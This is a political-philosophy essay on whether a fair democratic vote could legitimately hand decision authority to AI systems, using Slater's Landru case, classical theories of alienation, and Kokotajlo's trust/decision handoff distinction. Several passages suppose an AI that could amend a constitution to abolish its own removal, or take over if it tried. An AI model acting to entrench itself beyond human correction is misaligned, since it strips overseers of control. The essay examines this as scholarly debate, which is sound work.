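# Whether a democratic vote could legitimately transfer decision authority to AI systems

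## The question and the argument from legitimate procedure

Democracies regularly let unelected officials make decisions. A legislature may create a central bank to set interest rates, or a constitutional court that can strike down the legislature's laws, and most citizens treat the results as binding even when they dislike them. Voters could in principle do the same with an AI system, whether they let it apply a single formula in the welfare system or let it govern. The question for political philosophy is whether such a vote would give the AI a right to rule or only the power to do so.

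The question is hardest for the procedural defence of human control. People usually worry that powerful AI might decide badly, but this concern should shrink if the systems get better. Some people therefore base the case for human control on fairness instead. They argue that elections, parliaments and courts are fair ways to settle disagreements, and would still have a claim to decide even if an AI decided better. On this view, a decision binds people because of how they reached it, not because it is correct.

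Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, draws on both kinds of reason in the constitution it wrote for Claude. It wants humans to oversee AI so that they can catch mistakes in a system's values. But it wants this oversight to run through "appropriate and legitimate channels", and someone who stole the model would gain no claim to its cooperation. The constitution also offers tests for legitimate power: whether people acquired it by a fair process, whether elections, courts and a free press can check it, and whether they acted openly. A parliament that openly voted to put an AI in charge would do well on process and openness, but it is less clear whether anything could check the AI afterwards.

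So the procedural defence invites a puzzle, because people can use a legitimate procedure to give power away. Step by step:

1. Human control of AI matters because it is legitimate procedure, whether or not humans decide better. *People who judge a ruler by the quality of its decisions reject this.*
2. Legitimate procedures may delegate, as legislatures do to central banks and courts. *Hardly anyone rejects this.*
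3. What a people may delegate in part, it may hand over whole. *People who think that self-government cannot be given away reject this.*
4. One fair vote is enough to hand it over. *People who think that authorization must be informed and renewed reject this.*
5. So a legitimate procedure may delegate control to an AI. *People who think that a fair vote is enough accept this, and everything above it.*

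Most of the dispute is about the premises that a people may hand over all of its decision authority and that one vote is enough to do so. These premises are easy to leave out, and the argument looks simpler without them. The conclusion is only that the transfer would be permissible, and a people may have the right to make a foolish choice. If that conclusion holds, anyone who opposes AI rule purely on procedural grounds would have to drop the objection once a referendum approved the transfer.

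### Legitimacy, authority, delegation and alienation

Legitimacy here means the moral right to make binding decisions for others. Sociologists often use the word differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Max Weber considered a regime legitimate when its participants believe in it, whether from tradition, faith in a leader or trust in its legality.

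People can believe that an authority is legitimate when it is not. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, mention Enron and Volkswagen, which the public thought were upstanding companies until their misconduct came out. They expect more such errors with automated decision systems, since people stop questioning what they use every day and a computer's output looks objective. A landslide vote for rule by AI would therefore prove that the public believed the AI had the right to rule, but would not by itself prove that this belief was correct.

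Being better at making decisions would not give an AI system the right to make them either. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of a friend who spends impulsively while you invest well. You would manage your friend's money better, but that doesn't give you the right to manage it. Your friend could give you that right by asking you to do it. It is unclear whether a whole people can transfer authority in the same way, because a majority would be handing over the affairs of everyone who voted no as well as its own.

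Decision authority is the power to make binding decisions. An adviser does not have it, however good the advice, if someone else may reject the recommendations.

A grant of decision authority can be a delegation, which the giver can supervise, limit and withdraw, or an alienation, which the giver has no right to take back. Hobbes and Locke illustrate the difference. Hobbes's subjects transfer their rights to a sovereign, and no further question about its legitimacy arises as long as it protects them. Locke's citizens transfer authority to a ruler who loses the right to rule by losing their consent or overstepping natural law. In the numbered argument, the meaning of "delegate" can shift from Locke's kind of transfer to Hobbes's without anyone noticing.

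Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that delegation to central banks, courts and agencies works because the legislature or the electorate can monitor them, assess their performance and revoke their authority. Rost fears that this relation would reverse with an AI far more capable than its overseers, with the AI understanding the people much better than they understand it. A statute might then call an arrangement a delegation even though nobody could supervise it.

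### Why a procedure might confer legitimacy

Not every fair procedure seems to make its decisions binding, so anyone who claims that one does needs to explain why. The philosopher David Estlund's challenge, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that flipping a coin is also fair. An election's authority must therefore come from something a coin flip lacks. Democratic theorists have proposed several answers, and three of them may lead to different conclusions about a transfer of authority to an AI.

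One is equal influence. People who live together cannot avoid being constrained by laws, but on Stone and Mittelstadt's account they can object to an arrangement in which some people decide for others. Democracy answers this objection by giving each citizen the same capacity to affect the outcome. A referendum on AI rule passes this test on the day of the vote, since every voter has an equal say. It is less clear whether the AI rule that follows passes it. If no citizen has any influence over the AI, then all citizens have equal influence, and a person who cares only about how citizens stand toward one another might be content with that.

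Even "none" may be too hopeful, because people have to build and maintain the AI system. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk for American judges deciding whether to detain them before trial. Its maker, Northpointe, gained influence over detention that had belonged to the state. The engineers behind an AI government would have similar influence over everything it decides.

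Authorship is a more demanding reason. Rousseau held that laws are legitimate only if citizens actively participate in justifying them, and that nobody else can represent a citizen's will. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) gives a milder version, drawing on the legal scholar Robert Post, in which law can claim people's allegiance when they write and revise it in forums that they already see as representing them. It therefore recommends putting important rules about AI in statutes or agency rulemaking, scheduling their amendment, and requiring officials to answer petitions for change. If legitimacy depends on authorship, a people that installs an AI legislator is the author of the law that installs it but not of the laws the AI then makes, even if those are exactly the laws the people would have written. An AI that only drafts bills for a human parliament does not raise this problem, provided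 that the parliament really decides.

Another reason to value democratic procedure is that it lets voters correct errors. They can dismiss a government that fails and later undo their own mistakes. Anthropic appeals to this reason when it hopes to keep humanity in "a good position from which to correct any mistakes". On this reasoning, whether a vote can legitimately transfer authority to AI systems depends on the terms. A transfer that voters can review and cancel may be legitimate, but an irrevocable one is not, even if the vote for it was unanimous. The answer can also change with the evidence, since Anthropic expects to give its models more autonomy as research provides better grounds for trusting them.

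Error correction fits poorly in a purely procedural defence, though. Anyone who values it because it leads to better decisions already partly accepts the outcome view, on which a right to rule depends on how good the resulting decisions are. They would have to say whether an AI that finds and repairs its own mistakes faster than an electorate does would have a stronger claim to rule.

### Landru

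In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (2025), the philosopher Joe Slater imagines a case that closely fits the puzzle. A team of psychologists, political theorists, computer scientists and philosophers builds an AI to design legislation. It is called Landru, after the computer that sets all policy for a society in a 1967 episode of *Star Trek*. Landru collects the population's preferences from surveys or social media, and nearly everyone agrees that its proposals are far better than the politicians'.

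After a while the politicians simply follow Landru's guidance. Much later, one politician departs from it, which surprises and outrages the citizens, and the result is bad. People start to ask what the politicians are for, since they have become expensive intermediaries. The country holds a referendum and decides to defer to Landru automatically. From then on Landru makes all policy, still drawing on the people's wishes and values.

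Slater built the story to test an argument by Alexander Guerrero, who proposes legislatures of about 300 citizens, chosen by lot, that each make laws on a single subject. Guerrero expects such bodies to follow public opinion more closely than elected politicians do and to govern better. Slater replies that if those two merits were decisive, Landru would be the better choice. It could change policy at any time, not just after an election, it could give every person's views equal weight, and it would cost less. Slater also stipulates that Landru decides ethically and has no desire to dominate anyone, which rules out the easy objections. Slater still thinks the citizens lose something, because they no longer authorize the policies they live under.

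Slater asks whether the resulting society is deficient and is little concerned with how it came about. But its origin is central to the puzzle about procedure, since only the referendum separates Landru from a usurper. The story omits the size of the majority and whether the voters could reverse their decision. Slater even allows that the idea of getting rid of the politicians may have come from Landru.

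### Handing off trust and handing off decisions

Since 2026, people who debate AI have used the word "handoff" for giving AI systems a position of trust, decision-making power, or both. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for the scenario *AI 2027*, distinguished the two in March 2026. You hand off trust when an AI could seriously harm you if it chose to, and you rely on it not to. You hand off decisions when you let it decide on its own, or when a human formally approves its choices but in practice accepts whatever it recommends.

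People already hand off both trust and decisions to AI on a small scale. A programmer who lets an AI write code that could contain security holes the programmer would not find has handed off some trust. If the programmer also accepts every design choice the AI proposes, they have handed off decisions too. On a large scale, Kokotajlo imagines two cases. In one, an AI could take over the world if it tried. In the other, a human committee approves a treaty negotiated by an AI with little scrutiny, because all the committee's earlier objections turned out to be mistaken.

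Handing off trust and handing off decisions need not go together. Kokotajlo compares the problem to a charity's board choosing a chief executive. A candidate may be honest, follow every order and leave quietly when asked, yet have such a different appetite for risk that the board would be wrong to appoint them. An AI might also control its own data centres, and so be dangerous, while humans still make the decisions about everything else. Kokotajlo expects the people who run AI programmes to hand off trust too early and decisions too late.

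Voters can easily decide in a referendum whether an AI system should make certain decisions. Trust in the system is harder to settle by vote because it depends on whether anyone could actually stop the system, and a referendum cannot give anyone that ability.

Landru also had most of its power before anybody voted. Parliament had routinely passed its proposals, which was already a handoff of decisions by Kokotajlo's definition, and the referendum turned that habit into a right. Real institutions could drift the same way. People tend to accept a machine's output by default, which is called automation bias, and *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes its users as becoming "functionally obedient". Officials also have a reason to defer, because they take the blame if they overrule good advice and things go wrong, as Slater's unlucky politician did, but can point to the adviser if they follow bad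 advice. Advice also shapes what the decider knows, so a president who makes every decision in person, but only from briefings written by an AI, has still given up some control over those decisions.

Anthropic compares healthy dependence on AI to the way people rely on a good doctor or an encyclopedia without checking every claim. Such dependence is healthy when people's trust responds to how reliable the source is. This suggests testing a parliament's reliance on AI by whether it would notice if the advice got worse, and whether it could then realistically refuse it. Counting how often the parliament rejects advice is a weaker test, since excellent advice would seldom deserve rejection. If the parliament could neither notice nor refuse, a law that merely told ministers to consult the AI would in effect give it decision authority, even though the voters who approved the law had approved only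 an adviser.

### A scale of cases

"Control" can mean very little or nearly everything, so it helps to specify some cases. The last column assumes that the vote leaves the rest of an ordinary constitution unchanged.

| What voters hand to the AI | What it then decides | Who may lawfully overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| One benefit formula | How much support each claimant receives under an existing statute | Appeal bodies, courts and the legislature |
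| Interest rates | The cost of borrowing across the economy | The legislature, by changing the law that grants the power |
| Sentencing | How long a convicted person spends in prison | Appeal courts in a single case, the legislature for the rules |
| All legislation | Every statute, including those on benefits, banking and crime | The voters, if the constitution still gives them a way |
| Power to amend the constitution | Who may vote, on what, and whether anyone may remove the AI | Nobody, unless the AI leaves such a power standing |

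The benefit formula is close to what governments already do. Stone and Mittelstadt point to insurance, where the state authorizes companies to set premiums within rules on capital and discrimination but does not decide what a particular customer pays. Small grants of authority can still go wrong. *The Digital Gorilla* describes a state that tried to delegate part of its authority over education to an AI system, then could not defend the results through normal administrative or legal processes because the algorithm was opaque.

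Toward the bottom of the table, less remains of the body that granted the authority. The scale does not track importance in any simple way, since interest rates affect almost everyone, mostly a little, whereas a sentence takes away one person's liberty. With benefits, interest rates and sentencing, the legislature still exists and can repeal the grant. Delegation becomes alienation somewhere in the last two cases. Once the AI makes all the laws, only the voters are left to object, and an AI that can amend the constitution could abolish the referendum that put it in office.

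Landru has at least as much authority as the AI that makes all the laws, because Slater's referendum gives it "all policy decisions". It is unclear from the story whether these include decisions about the constitution, which voters would want to know before the referendum.

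## The view that a fair vote is enough

On the permissive view, Landru would have a right to rule because the citizens gave it one in a fair referendum. People who hold this view accept every step of the numbered argument, but they need not think the referendum was a good idea.

Someone who defends human control on procedural grounds already accepts that a bad decision can be binding. If voters elect a fool or approve a ruinous tax cut, the losing side has to live with it. So that person cannot reject the vote for Landru because it was foolish. This holds even though the choice matters far more than a tax cut, since voters also have the right to make very important choices, such as whether their region should become a separate country. But the argument answers only the objection that the vote was unwise, and a procedural critic can still object if something else is wrong with it.

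Citizens of existing democracies also decide very little themselves. They elect a legislature every few years, it passes laws most voters never read, and officials fill in the details. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, points out that only a select few really take part in politics today, and suggests that rule by AI may be a smaller step than it looks.

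The obvious difference is that voters can dismiss politicians. *Democracy and Social Equality* discusses the idea that accountable officeholders are the people's agents, much as a lawyer is a client's agent, and so do not form a ruling class. An AI that nobody could dismiss would not be an agent in this sense. In *Democratic self-government and the algocratic shortcut*, Alnemr worries instead that government by algorithm gives citizens less voice and fewer occasions for civic engagement. A defender of the permissive view can admit that this is a real loss and still think that voters should decide whether to accept it.

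Someone would also have to impose any rule against holding the referendum. If judges block the vote, a handful of people decide how everyone else may be governed. If the ban comes from a constitution that voters approved eighty years ago, people who are nearly all dead overrule today's voters. A critic can reply that some bans protect voting. Many democracies forbid citizens to sell their votes, even when both sides consent, and few people think this makes those countries less self-governing. But a person who buys votes gains more influence than everybody else, whereas in the referendum on Landru every voter would give up the same power and no other voter would gain it.

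The philosopher Seth Lazar offers a more positive reason to think that a vote can confer a right to rule. In *Lecture I*, the first of two lectures on algorithms and political power, Lazar (2024) argues that power is fully justified only if the people who hold it have a right to it, as well as good ends and careful procedures. His example is the Oversight Board that Facebook set up to review its own decisions. The board's rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but it has no right to govern, because Facebook created it unilaterally. Lazar argues that this right must come from the community that lives under the power, through democratic procedures. He adds that people who have authorized a ruler have less to complain about when it makes an honest mistake, including those who could have voted but didn't.

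A referendum would seem to give Landru the voters' authorization that the Oversight Board lacks. Lazar still rejects rule by AI, partly because he doubts that it leaves citizens equal.

### Authorizing a power without making each decision

Stone and Mittelstadt explain in more detail how voters could authorize automated systems. They argue that individual consent fails in high-stakes cases because, for example, a defendant cannot choose a court that doesn't use risk scores. Relying on reasons that no reasonable person would reject also fails, because reasonable people disagree about whether a tool that predicts reoffending should err toward jailing harmless people or releasing dangerous ones. A democratic procedure can settle such disagreements while giving everyone equal influence.

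One objection is that most voters know too little to make technical decisions. Stone and Mittelstadt answer that voters and their representatives only need to decide who holds a power and within what limits. In their insurance example, nobody votes on the price of a particular driver's policy, but the insurer's power to set it still comes from an elected legislature. A legislature could likewise set guidelines for a system that screens benefit claims and let experts work out how to meet them.

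This supports the permissive view because it shows that citizens can have equal influence over a power without influencing its daily use. So the lack of a say on individual laws for Landru's citizens doesn't settle whether the arrangement is legitimate.

It helps much less with Landru itself. An insurer works under rules that it did not write and that the legislature can tighten next year, whereas an AI that makes all the laws also writes the rules for AI. Stone and Mittelstadt also ask for more than a single vote, including clear policies from candidates, regular elections and ways to appeal. They are writing about automated decision systems, such as software for university admissions or pretrial detention, not general rule by AI. They also allow that constitutional essentials, meaning basic rights and the roles of the main institutions, may still need reasons that every reasonable citizen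 could accept. Making Landru the legislature would change those essentials, so on their account a majority might not be enough.

Stone and Mittelstadt do accept that legitimacy comes in degrees. No democracy gives rich and poor the same influence, and they follow the philosopher Daniel Viehoff in holding that a procedure confers less legitimacy the further it is from giving people equal influence. If the AI's manufacturer had paid for most of the campaign, the referendum would confer less legitimacy than a fairer one, and possibly none.

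### Sætra's technocracy

Sætra goes further and defends a government in which AI makes policy. He argues that the first task of politics is to find out what a society's fundamental values are, so that people can judge policies by them, and that governments should carry out the policies that best serve those values. He also argues that AI is better than humans at finding and enacting such policies in certain areas, including science, engineering and complex economic questions.

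To test the argument, Sætra asks whether a society that discovers a "magical decision box" of unknown origin should use it. People give the box goals and constraints, and it produces policies. In rigorous tests it does much better than human experts, and nobody has found a major error, but nobody can work out how it reasons.

He assumes that AI is better at policy, and says that readers may treat his paper as "null and void" until this comes true. He also assumes that the AI does not nudge people based on their personality profiles, and he sets aside bias, privacy and the loss of freedom. The remaining objections are political: that people need political activity, that legitimacy requires participation, that machines lack morality, that nobody could understand the AI's decisions, and that nobody would be accountable for them.

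On legitimacy, Sætra replies that AI rule might make citizens more equal than any democracy does. They would be equally free to debate the direction of society and "equally deprived of participation in policy formation". He adds that politics might become easier to follow if it dealt only with fundamental values. He mentions WeBuildAI, a project in which people helped design the algorithm for a food donation service. The service became more efficient, and people thought its results were fairer.

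His conclusion holds only if humans keep democratic control over the society's goals, supervise the AI, and can step in if it fails or if they want to use it less. A human council or the companies that make the AI must also answer for its decisions. Under these conditions, Sætra's citizens delegate their authority rather than alienate it, so they hand over less than Landru's may have done.

Sætra's argument also differs from the permissive one in starting from the outcome view's premise that governments should carry out the best policies, and he deliberately stays agnostic about the value of democracy. He formally states the objection from legitimacy as a prediction that people "will not deem" such a government legitimate. Letting people help design the algorithm might change their beliefs, but a defender of the permissive view has to show that the AI would have a moral right to rule.

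It is also hard to separate values from policy. An AI instructed to protect both liberty and safety must still decide how much of one to give up for the other, and it would face that choice in nearly every law about the police. *AI for Governance Belongs in Mechanism, Not Policy* (2020), an address to a conference on digital governance, instead applies the computer science principle of separating mechanism from policy. It concludes that AI may help carry out policy but has no legitimate role in defining it. A defender of the permissive view would ask why voters may not give AI that role.

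In a summary of his work published by the University of Oslo, Sætra argues that people who care about human involvement in politics may need new and stronger defences of it. Many philosophers now defend democracy by appealing to equality, and it is not obvious that this defence is strong enough.

### Equality under a ruler who is not a person

In *Rule Over None II*, Kolodny (2014) denies that democracy is valuable because it gives people what they want or because it is a kind of self-government. In his book *The Pecking Order* (2023), he justifies democracy by appeal to claims against inferiority, the idea that nobody should stand above or below anybody else. Viehoff also connects democracy with equality, and Stone and Mittelstadt draw on both philosophers for their account of equal influence.

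If unequal power is wrong because it places some people above others, rule by an AI might avoid that wrong. If an AI replaced a king, every human being would be a subject and none would stand above another. Lechterman makes this argument in *The Perfect Politician* about an imaginary "algocrat", an AI that governs by its own judgment of justice and the common good. Unlike a dictator, the algocrat does not live among the citizens or enjoy social privileges because of its power. Lechterman therefore suspects that defences of democracy based on social equality cannot rule it out. Democracy might even be less equal in this respect, since elected politicians are people with more power than their neighbours.

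Lechterman mentions the possible answer that citizens would feel alienated from laws that did not come from their own agency. But this answer relies on something close to self-government, so anyone who agrees with Kolodny that self-government is not the point of democracy will find it hard to use.

A more practical reply is that an AI has designers, owners and operators, who would have more power than everyone else. Sætra accepts that putting AI in power also puts its makers in power to some extent, and notes that most of them want to make a profit. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) gives the example of the COMPAS risk scores. By choosing one definition of fairness over another, the head of the company behind COMPAS could influence thousands of bail decisions in many jurisdictions. Previously, nobody could do that except through the proper legislative and judicial processes.

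A defender of this view might try to remove the makers' influence by having the state buy the AI, publish how it works and make it impossible for anyone to change its decisions. Sætra says that no particular group would have reason to object to the rule of a magical decision box if no human had created it.

But locking the engineers out would leave the AI itself holding the power. On Lazar's rough test, a system has power over people if it can substantially affect them, could act otherwise and is not under anyone else's effective control. An AI government would pass this test more clearly once the engineers were locked out, and nobody could then repair it. Lazar also thinks that a government of algorithms with no living designers would still need a right to govern. Letting some people steer the AI therefore puts them above the other citizens, while letting nobody steer it makes everyone subject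 to the AI.

It is unclear whether being subject to a machine makes people inferior in the sense that worries Kolodny. A hurricane has enormous power over a town, but the residents do not rank below it. An AI legislature differs because it gives orders that people are supposed to obey. Still, if an AI is not a person, obeying it does not place them below anyone.

Lazar doubts that a society that hands over self-government in important areas to computer models would be a society of equals. He gives little argument for this at that point, but his account of social equality suggests one. He thinks equals have the same opportunity to shape the shared terms of their lives, even if they never use it. Nobody has that opportunity under Landru. Whether the citizens are still equals depends on whether equality requires a share in power or only that nobody has less of it than anyone else.

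Some philosophers would say that the main issue is domination rather than equality. On this view, people are dominated when they are subject to a power that could interfere with them at will, even if it never does. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) recalls the Roman idea that slaves are unfree no matter how much latitude their master gives them. The slaves of one kind master may all be equals and still be unfree. Pettit is replying to Kolodny, who has challenged the importance that republicans like Pettit give to this idea of freedom. The equality argument is therefore strongest for someone who sides with Kolodny, and even then it works only if no company or official can steer the AI.

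### Whether a vote's legitimacy passes to what it creates

The permissive argument also assumes that whatever a legitimate procedure creates is legitimate too, so a fair vote to give AI systems authority would make that authority legitimate.

A fair vote cannot be enough in every case. Suppose a religious minority makes up a tenth of a country's population. In a referendum as fair as the one on Landru, with every adult voting and an honest count, the other nine-tenths vote to take away the minority's right to vote. A year later the remaining voters elect a new parliament, which raises everyone's taxes. Hardly anyone would say that this parliament has the same right to rule the minority as the old one had.

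The permissive defender needs a procedural explanation of what went wrong, because a pure proceduralist cannot judge a decision by its result. Members of the minority had a reason to accept the votes they lost, because they had the same say as everyone else and would have it again next time. The referendum took that reason away. A procedural view can therefore refuse to recognize some decisions without asking whether they are wise.

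A defender will say that the vote for Landru is different, since everyone loses the same thing. But suppose the majority feels ashamed and abolishes its own right to vote as well, leaving the existing laws in force permanently. Nobody now treats the minority as inferior, so part of its complaint is gone. But its members still have no say in the laws they live under, and it does little to help them that their neighbours have none either.

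People who voted against Landru could make the same complaint, because the majority gave up their say for them. If losers have to accept a vote only because no person stands above them, the vote for Landru still binds them. If they have to accept it because they will have an equal say in the next one, the referendum removes their reason for accepting its result. The second explanation seems better because it explains both why people put up with losing elections and why the minority would still have a complaint after everyone lost the right to vote.

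### What a permissive defender can concede

The defender can concede this much and still hold that a fair vote confers legitimacy on whatever arrangement it creates, provided that the arrangement places no group of citizens below another and that the losers keep an equal say in whether it continues. The first condition rules out the vote against the minority and an AI that its manufacturer could secretly steer. The second rules out an AI that can amend the constitution and abolish the voters' power to remove it.

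Voters could still legitimately let an AI calculate benefits, set interest rates or decide criminal sentences. They could even let it make all legislation, if they kept a working way to overrule or replace the AI.

Some defenders will reject the second condition. They may say that a people can limit its own later choices to prevent an error it foresees, as it does with a constitution. Critics will say that giving up every later choice is more like selling oneself into slavery. Defenders who reject the condition have to rely on the equality argument alone, and their position requires an AI that no one controls.

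Someone can accept the narrower principle without having to obey the AI in everything. Lazar distinguishes resisting a ruler from resisting one of its decisions, and a citizen could disobey a particular law while accepting the AI's right to make laws.

The narrower principle still has consequences that many opponents of AI rule would dislike. Suppose a country votes fairly to let an AI set its taxes, keeps the power to take the job back, and makes sure that no company can interfere. People who wanted human legislators to set taxes may be right that the AI will do it worse, but under this principle, a bad choice by voters does not alone make the arrangement illegitimate.

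## The view that self-government cannot be given away

Suppose Landru's citizens vote, by a large majority and after a fair campaign, to put the AI in charge with no way to remove it. People who think that self-government cannot be given away would call this vote void, much as most courts would refuse to enforce a contract in which someone sold himself into slavery. In the numbered argument, they reject the step from delegating some authority to handing over all of it. They disagree among themselves about whether voters could hand over all authority temporarily.

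The comparison with slavery is old, and it was first used to argue that a people can give up self-government. In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau reports that the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius asked why, if one man can make himself a slave, a whole people could not make itself subject to a king. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to show either that a person cannot make himself a slave or that a people differs from a person.

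### The case for a permanent transfer

Hobbes argues in *Leviathan* (1651) that people who naturally love liberty accept a ruler because without one they would live in a state of war. In chapter 18, *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, he describes the agreement by which they escape it. Each person promises all the others to treat the acts of a single ruler as his own. The majority chooses this ruler, who may be a man or an assembly and who promises nothing in return.

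Hobbes concludes that the subjects can never take the power back without the ruler's permission. The ruler cannot have broken the agreement, because he was not a party to it. The subjects cannot complain that he has wronged them either, because they have authorized everything he does. Hobbes also has a practical argument against attaching conditions to the grant. If some subjects say that the ruler has broken the terms and others deny it, nobody has the authority to settle the matter, and they are back to fighting.

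Hobbes's argument would justify a permanent vote for Landru only if the alternative were war. Voters in a working democracy already have peace, as well as judges and elections to settle whether a government has broken its terms. Governments that lose elections usually leave without a fight. The argument would be more persuasive in a country coming out of a civil war, if its factions trusted a machine more than they trusted one another. Even there, on Hobbes's view, the AI would have a right to rule only while it protected people.

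Hobbes allows a sovereign to give away minor powers, such as coining money, but thinks the main powers are useless separately. He argues that a ruler who gives away control of the army keeps the courts "in vain", because nobody will enforce their judgments. Similarly, a parliament that let an AI command the army and the police, and kept only the right to repeal the arrangement, might be unable to enforce the repeal.

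### Giving away a power that nobody has

In the *Second Treatise* (1689), Locke argues that people cannot give a ruler more power than they have themselves. He holds that nobody has the right to destroy himself, so nobody can give a ruler absolute power, which would let the ruler destroy his subjects whenever he liked. For the same reason, Locke says, a man cannot make himself a slave by contract.

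The premise rests on Locke's religious belief that people are God's property, made to last for as long as God pleases. Readers who don't believe this need another reason to think that people lack authority over their own lives, and countries that allow assisted dying seem to assume that people have it. Locke himself does not apply the premise very strictly. *John Locke*, an introduction to his views on suicide, points out that Locke accepts that a slave may bring about his own death by refusing to obey his master.

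The argument rules out only an AI with unlimited power, such as one that can rewrite the constitution as it likes. Locke accepts that people may sell themselves into drudgery, as long as the master's power has limits. By the same reasoning, a people could place itself under an AI that had to respect everyone's life and basic rights.

Locke has another argument, which does not depend on the claim that God owns people. He holds that the people give the legislature its power to make laws. Because they authorized it "only to make Laws, and not to make Legislators", it cannot transfer that power to anyone else. On this view, a parliament that passed a statute making an AI system the legislator would be giving away something that belonged to the voters, even if the vote were unanimous.

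Locke's argument does not rule out a referendum, because he says that the people may decide who makes their laws, as Landru's citizens did. He writes of laws made by "such Men", but his argument does not depend on the lawmakers being human. So on his view it matters a great deal whether the voters or their representatives approve the transfer, and many discussions of "a democratic vote" do not specify which.

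Locke thinks that the people can never give up the power to remove a legislature that betrays them, even by promising not to use it. Lawmakers hold their power on trust, he says, and forfeit it if they abuse it. He also thinks that the people have a right to prevent tyranny as well as to escape it, because telling them that they may set up a new legislature once they are already in chains is "rather Mockery than Relief".

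Locke's position on a permanent AI that never abused its trust is less clear. He calls the legislature "sacred and unalterable" in the hands where the community has placed it, and he lets the people remove it only when it acts against their trust. People who simply tired of a well-behaved AI might therefore have no right to dismiss it. Locke requires that the people be able to undo a transfer after a betrayal, but he may not require that they be able to undo it whenever they change their minds, as most democrats would want.

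### Promising to will what somebody else wills

Rousseau's objection is stronger. In *That Sovereignty Is Inalienable*, a chapter of *The Social Contract*, he argues that a people can hand over its power but not its will. A people may say that it wants what a certain man wants today, but not that it will want whatever he wants tomorrow. Rousseau thinks it absurd for a will to bind itself for the future, and he holds that no will has to consent to something that is not for its own good. If a people promises simply to obey, it stops being a people, because its members no longer decide anything together.

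This argument is persuasive about kings, whose wishes tend to drift away from the common good. Rousseau grants that a ruler's wishes might keep matching the people's, but says this would happen by chance rather than by design. Landru is a harder case because its designers built it to match the people's wishes. It keeps collecting the citizens' preferences, so its future decisions may well follow their wishes as they change.

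Rousseau could still answer that predicting someone's choice is different from their making it. If your husband always orders the dish you would have picked, you get the dinner you wanted, but you have not chosen it. This difference matters for laws only if citizens need to make their laws themselves, and it will not persuade people who care only about results. Rousseau's claim that a people dissolves itself by promising to obey is also factually too strong, since Newfoundland's legislature gave up self-government in 1933 and its voters were deciding the country's future fifteen years later.

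Rousseau concludes that any law the people have not ratified in person is void, and that the English, who think themselves free, are free only while they elect their members of parliament. This would rule out an AI legislature, even one that voters could dismiss every year, but it would also rule out the House of Commons. Most people who object to rule by AI want to keep their parliaments, so they cannot rely on this argument without explaining why a parliament may stand in for the people and an AI may not.

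Rousseau is much more willing to let the people delegate carrying out the laws than making them. Government in this sense is only a commission, and the people can "limit, modify or recover at pleasure" the power they have lent. His citizens could therefore let an AI run the welfare office or draft bills for them to vote on. He also says that a ruler's commands may count as the general will if the people are free to oppose them but stay silent. An AI whose laws took effect unless the citizens vetoed them might pass that test, provided the citizens could follow what it was doing. But such an arrangement is hard to reconcile with his demand that they ratify every law in person.

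Rousseau's own social contract requires a total surrender, in which every member gives himself and all his rights to the community. He thinks this leaves people free because each gains over the others the same right he gives them over himself. Landru's citizens also all give up the same thing, but that equality would not be enough for Rousseau, because they give it to something outside the group, over which none of them gains any right.

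David Ellerman, an economist and philosopher, makes a related argument about responsibility. If you rent a van to somebody who uses it in a robbery without your knowledge, the crime is theirs. But if you hire yourself out as a driver and drive the van in the robbery on your employer's orders, the court will convict you as well, whatever your contract says about who was in charge. Ellerman concludes that people cannot really transfer control over their own actions. They can only cooperate with somebody else, and they remain responsible when they do. He therefore considers a contract to become another person's instrument invalid, because the control it is meant to transfer stays with the person who signed it.

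Ellerman's *The Libertarian Case for Slavery (A Spoof on Nozick)* discusses the political version of such a contract, the *pactum subjectionis*, by which a people subjects itself to a ruler. The argument has some force against Landru, because the police officers who enforced Landru's laws would still be responsible for what they did, just as they would be if they had followed a person's orders.

Ellerman's objection does not depend on the transfer being permanent. He objects to ordinary employment on the same grounds, because an employee is as responsible for his actions as a slave is, and the two contracts differ only in length. He would therefore reject an AI that ruled in its own name even for a year, but accept one that acted as the people's agent while they remained in charge.

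Many readers will think that an argument that also rules out having a job proves too much. It also seems possible to lose control of something and still be responsible for it. If you lend your car to a drunk friend who crashes it, you share the blame even though you weren't driving. People who voted for Landru might likewise be responsible for installing it but unable to control it. That would be an excellent reason to vote against the transfer, but it would not make the transfer void.

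### Being free to stop being free

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that society should leave people alone in matters that concern only themselves. He discusses slavery contracts because they seem to be an exception to this principle, since he thinks the law is right to treat them as void.

Mill argues that we let people make their own choices out of respect for their liberty, and that their choices are also evidence of what suits them. Someone who sells himself into slavery uses his liberty once and gives up every later use of it. After that, his staying is no evidence that he wants to stay. Mill concludes that freedom cannot require that a person "should be free not to be free".

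The point about evidence applies well to AI rule. If voters have kept Landru for twenty years when they could have removed it, that is some evidence that they like it, but their obedience is very little evidence if they cannot remove it.

Mill's argument applies only to transfers that are both permanent and close to total. It doesn't rule out every choice that closes off options, such as emigrating, having children or undergoing irreversible surgery, because Mill accepts that life constantly requires people to limit their freedom. But he thinks people should perhaps have some freedom to withdraw from every contract except those about money, and he discusses Wilhelm von Humboldt's proposal that contracts for personal services should expire after a fixed time. His argument would not rule out an AI that sets interest rates, or even one that makes all the laws until the voters decide otherwise.

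The American philosopher Robert Nozick took the opposite view of slavery contracts. Layman, in *Nozick, Self-Ownership, and the Problem of Self-Enslavement*, describes Nozick's position as an asymmetry in which you may enslave yourself but not anybody else. This follows fairly naturally from the idea that people own themselves, since owners can usually sell what they own.

Some of Nozick's admirers deny that he held this view. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he tells a story about people who sell shares in their rights until whoever holds a majority of the shares has authority over them. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) calls critics incautious for reading the view into this story, which it interprets as an allegory of how state power grows. That may be right about the story, but elsewhere in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* Nozick says outright that a free system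 would let someone sell himself into slavery.

Layman reports that Nozick later said he had never been convinced by the position but could not see how to avoid it. Layman suggests avoiding it by arguing that people own themselves because they continue to shape their own lives, not because they once did. On this view, a person who sold himself would destroy the basis of his self-ownership. Layman admits that Nozick's premises do not require this view.

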